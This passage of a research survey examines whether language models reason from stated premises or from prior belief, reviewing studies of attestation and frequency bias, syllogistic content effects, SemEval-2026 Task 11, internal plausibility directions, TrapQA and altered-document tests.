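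Fine-tuning on the other datasets provides stronger evidence of harm. LLaMA-3-8B's adversarial score fell from 61.7 to 57.5 after training on RTE and to 58.9 after training on MNLI, with no improvement on consistent pairs. DeepSeek-8B's score fell by about 3 points in both cases. These results are some evidence against the idea that models simply copy the frequency pattern in their training data, because the pattern is much weaker in RTE and MNLI than in the entailment graphs.

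Entailment-graph training reduced LLaMA-3-8B's attestation bias but increased its relative frequency bias. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* reports that the model's AttBias score fell from 23.1 to 6.0, while its frequency gap grew by more than 10 points. The two scales are not comparable, but the model's adversarial score stayed steady, which suggests that the large reduction in attestation bias came with little loss.

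Rewriting the premises with other names had a less favourable result. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, the baselines scored 8.80 and 14.57 points higher on frequency-adversarial pairs than on consistent ones. This is the opposite of the frequency bias reported in 2023, which therefore does not appear in every experiment. With the rewritten premises, scores were 19.83 and 9.70 points lower on adversarial pairs than on consistent ones. A likely reason is that the method checks whether the hypothesis holds for other names, and a general hypothesis holds for more of them.

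## Whether newer models still answer from belief instead of the premise

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the random-premise or frequency tests on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest follow-up is the frequency study by Cheng and colleagues, which used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The evidence on newer models comes from tests of related behaviour, in which models judge syllogisms, tell similar scientists apart or answer questions about altered documents. None of these tests compares attested hypotheses with unattested ones or controls how common the predicates are. They can show whether a model's beliefs still interfere with its reasoning, but not how large the two biases reported in 2023 are now.

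### Syllogisms and the content effect

Reasoners do better when a problem's content supports the correct logical answer, and worse when it conflicts with it. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this content effect with a pair of syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. If all students read and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, though it may seem to, because the essay writers might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept the same argument when it concludes that some students are professors.

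The content effect is broader than attestation bias because it also includes rejecting a valid argument when its conclusion seems false. Researchers who study it usually decide from common knowledge which conclusions are true, instead of asking each model.

The effect depends on the problem's difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues also gave people and models simple inferences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", with a choice between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Content made no significant difference to accuracy on these, but it made a large difference on syllogisms. The 2023 entailment pairs were probably harder than the puddle questions, because the model also had to decide whether anything followed.

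The effect in newer models ranges from almost nothing to very large. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, some with nonsense words. They compared accuracy on consistent and adversarial items, sorted by whether the conclusion was believable. The table shows five of the models, with a last row calculated from the make-up of the test set.

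| Model | Consistent | Adversarial | Gap (points) | Valid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 | 46.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 | 99.0% |
| Always answering "invalid" | 78.0% | 25.6% | 52.4 | 0% |

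The last row shows a flaw in the measure. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which put 64 invalid arguments among the 82 consistent items but only 20 among the 78 adversarial ones. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score much higher on the consistent items and seem extremely biased, even though belief played no part in its answers. Llama 3.2 3B rejected most valid arguments, so its gap of 46.9 points may have little to do with belief. The small gaps of the best models are more reliable, because those models got nearly everything right in both groups.

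### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to the content effect. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because both premises would still hold if some canines were birds.

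The organisers' measure is the average of two differences in accuracy:

- the difference between plausible and implausible arguments that are equally valid or invalid
- the difference between valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible or implausible

Only the first of these measures the influence of belief. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 0 on the first and 100 on the second, for a total content effect of 50.

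Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, entered a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They compared having the model judge the arguments itself with having it only rewrite them in a standard form, such as "All B are A". In the second method, a program then checked the form against a table of the 24 valid types of syllogism. These are their results on the test data.

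| Task | Who judges validity | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Gemini 3 Flash | 98.43% | 2.13 |
| English | Rule-based program | 100% | 0 |
| 12 languages, with irrelevant premises added | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.98% | 7.29 |
| 12 languages, with irrelevant premises added | Rule-based program | 90.63% | 3.00 |

The perfect English score shows that Gemini could translate every argument correctly into logical form, so most of the remaining difficulty was in judging the arguments. The program also made mistakes in the multilingual task, partly because Gemini sometimes passed it an irrelevant premise. *Thinking in Schemas* (Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a smaller content effect when a model works out an argument's logical form before judging the argument itself.

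Muhamad and colleagues also report a weaker result for Gemini in the same paper, with 92.10% accuracy and a content effect of 10.63 on unaltered English arguments. These figures come from an initial experiment to choose a way of rewriting the arguments. The researchers used the development data for such comparisons but do not specify which data produced these figures. The weaker result should not replace the test result, but it suggests that Gemini's score varies considerably with the items or the prompt.

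The English test result also depends on only four mistakes, two of which the team attributed to plausibility. They describe one of those two. Given the premises that no bikes are cars and that every bike is a vehicle, Gemini accepted the conclusion that some vehicles are bikes. The official answer is "invalid", because the premises do not state that any bikes exist. However, several forms in the team's own table of valid forms also require assuming that something exists, so Gemini's answer is defensible.

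In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), another team warned that the data and measures may not reliably separate a real content effect from statistical noise. The English leaderboard ranking was sensitive to small differences in content effect. One entry with 99.48% accuracy had a content effect of 1.06 and a combined score of 57.68, while another with 97.91% accuracy scored 95.81 because its content effect was only 0.02. A single error can lower the combined score much more than a few errors that happen to fall evenly across the four kinds of argument.

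### Plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause of the content effect in the internal workings of ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their measure avoids the problem of models that favour one answer:

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, plausible − accuracy on valid, implausible) + (accuracy on invalid, implausible − accuracy on invalid, plausible)]

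A general preference for "valid" or "invalid" cancels out, and a model that judged only by plausibility would score 1. For Qwen2.5-32B, the four accuracies were 100.00%, 60.92%, 98.04% and 67.50%, which gives a score of (0.391 + 0.305) / 2, or about 0.35.

A model represents its input as lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. The researchers averaged the activations for arguments that a model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The difference is a direction that represents validity in that model. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false.

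The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that the researchers examined most closely. Validity's similarity with two unrelated control concepts was only about 0.1 in absolute value. Models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects.

To test for a causal link, the researchers added the plausibility direction to a model's activations or subtracted it as the model judged validity. In some of the later layers, this reversed most of the model's answers. They then calculated the average difference between a model's activations on the two tasks and used it to steer the model away from plausibility. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 81.62% to 82.21%.

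This is better evidence than error rates alone that what a model takes to be true affects its judgements of validity, but it does not show that the model retrieves memorised statements. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that validity and plausibility overlap because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, but they did not test this.

### Choosing between similar scientists

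In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether familiar associations can outweigh a condition in the prompt. In one part of their benchmark, TrapQA, each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people and adds a fact that rules one of them out. In their example, the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. It may still answer Einstein because it strongly associates him with relativity.

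The models had no web access. In the main test, they saw only the description and the two names, so they had to recall the relevant facts. In a second version, the prompt also included both scientists' profiles. The researchers also asked separately about the deciding fact for each candidate, to find out whether a model that chose wrongly knew that fact.

| Model | Thinking | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors with both facts known |
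|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 0% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Chat | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Reasoner | 10.56% | 0% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.50% | 0% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.15% | 0% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 0% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 0% | 53.00% |

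Many errors were not due to ignorance. With thinking set to low, Claude knew both deciding facts for 76% of the 2,925 questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Gemini's low error rate should be read with some caution because an unspecified version of Gemini helped write the questions.

These errors differ from attestation bias because the task requires the model to use memorized facts, and the mistake is failing to apply them to the condition in the question. The errors nearly disappeared when the prompt supplied the profiles, which is evidence against the idea that these models generally answer from their own associations instead of the text they are given.

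The other part of TrapQA is closer to that idea, because the prompt describes the whole situation. For example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions of this type, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model. The deciding condition is often only implied, so some errors may come from missing the implication rather than overriding the text.

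### A theorem about frequency

Hu and colleagues explain such errors with a mathematical model. A prompt activates two competing "paths", each made up of a cue and the task that the cue suggests. At the car wash, the shortcut path goes from "50 metres" to choosing a way to travel, and the correct path goes from "car wash" to what washing a car requires. Each path has a prior, meaning its frequency in the training text. Their theorem states that, approximately,

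P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≥ (prior of shortcut path / prior of correct path) × (confidence of shortcut path / confidence of correct path)

A path's confidence is the probability that it gives its own answer. If the shortcut path is four times as common and both paths have the same confidence, the model is at least about four times as likely to give the wrong answer.

This conclusion follows largely from the theorem's assumptions. Two of these are that nothing else in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two paths once it has activated them, and that the shortcut path is at least as confident as the correct one. The theorem therefore describes what happens when prior frequency outweighs the prompt, but it is not evidence that this happens in real models. Hu and colleagues extend the result to prompts that do change the relative weight, and show that the model still takes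 the shortcut if that path is sufficiently more frequent. They did not measure those frequencies because the training data are not public.

Their data rule out the simplest frequency explanation, that models favour the more famous scientist. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but all the models made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, had an error rate of 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. The researchers suggest that errors depend instead on how strongly a model associates a person with a particular award, field or institution. These results do not test relative frequency bias, which concerns predicates.

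### Questions about altered documents

The practical concern behind the 2023 study was that a model asked about a company's rulebook might answer from memory. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *MemoReason* by testing nine models on documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing the names, numbers and dates, using rules to keep each version coherent, so that parts still added up to their totals and events stayed in order.

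Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine models, answered 95.67% of the questions correctly for the real articles and 92.30% for the fictitious ones, so its error rate was 1.78 times as high on the fictitious articles. Where the altered details changed the answer and the question required some reasoning, every model did significantly worse on the fictitious articles, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points.

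However, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to those reasoning questions about fictitious articles matched the real article. Familiar content evidently helped the models, but their errors did not come simply from reciting it. Invented names may also be harder to keep track of, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with belief. The name-swapping results from 2023 have the same problem.

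A text that mixes familiar facts with changed ones seems harder for models than one in which everything is new. When the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers in an article, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the article became completely fictitious. A fully fictitious article gives a model little to confuse with what it learned in training. A real rulebook is more likely to be like the partly changed articles, because it may resemble other companies' rules and differ in a few details.

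Some questions asked for information that the document did not contain, so the correct response was to decline to answer. A model that relied on memory should answer these more often when the subject is real. On the reasoning questions of this type, two models did significantly better with fictitious articles, one did significantly worse, and the other six, including Claude, showed no clear difference.

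### Proofs and longer reasoning

AI systems can clearly reason from premises. In 2026 they solved open problems in mathematics with computer-checked proofs, and a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps, however plausible the step seems. In September, a group of about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026). *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems.

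The proofs are weaker evidence of how often a model follows the premises in an ordinary answer. A system working on a proof can discard any number of failed attempts, whereas the tests above score the answer it gives. Mathematical premises also rarely contradict what a model believes, although a proof by contradiction starts from an assumption that turns out to be false.

Models can also stick closely to stated premises without a checker. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models short descriptions of two causes and their common effect, then asked how likely one of the three was. Most models relied more on the stated causes than people did and allowed less for unmentioned ones. The task had no single correct answer, and allowing for unmentioned causes is often sensible in real situations.

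Longer reasoning reduces the influence of belief in some tests but not in others. In the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, writing out the steps lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B. But across their models, it did not make the internal directions for validity and plausibility significantly less similar, so the models seem to have avoided the error without separating the two ideas. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the altered documents than on the real ones with low reasoning effort, and 4.4 points lower with high effort.

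A model can also fail to apply a premise because of an answer it has already given. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, general rules about invented things and then added new facts one at a time. Nearly all handled new facts better when the facts supported their previous answer than when they overturned it. Several correctly identified a new fact as weakening their conclusion but kept the conclusion. The invented words had no meaning in the training text, so the beliefs these models kept were formed during the conversation.
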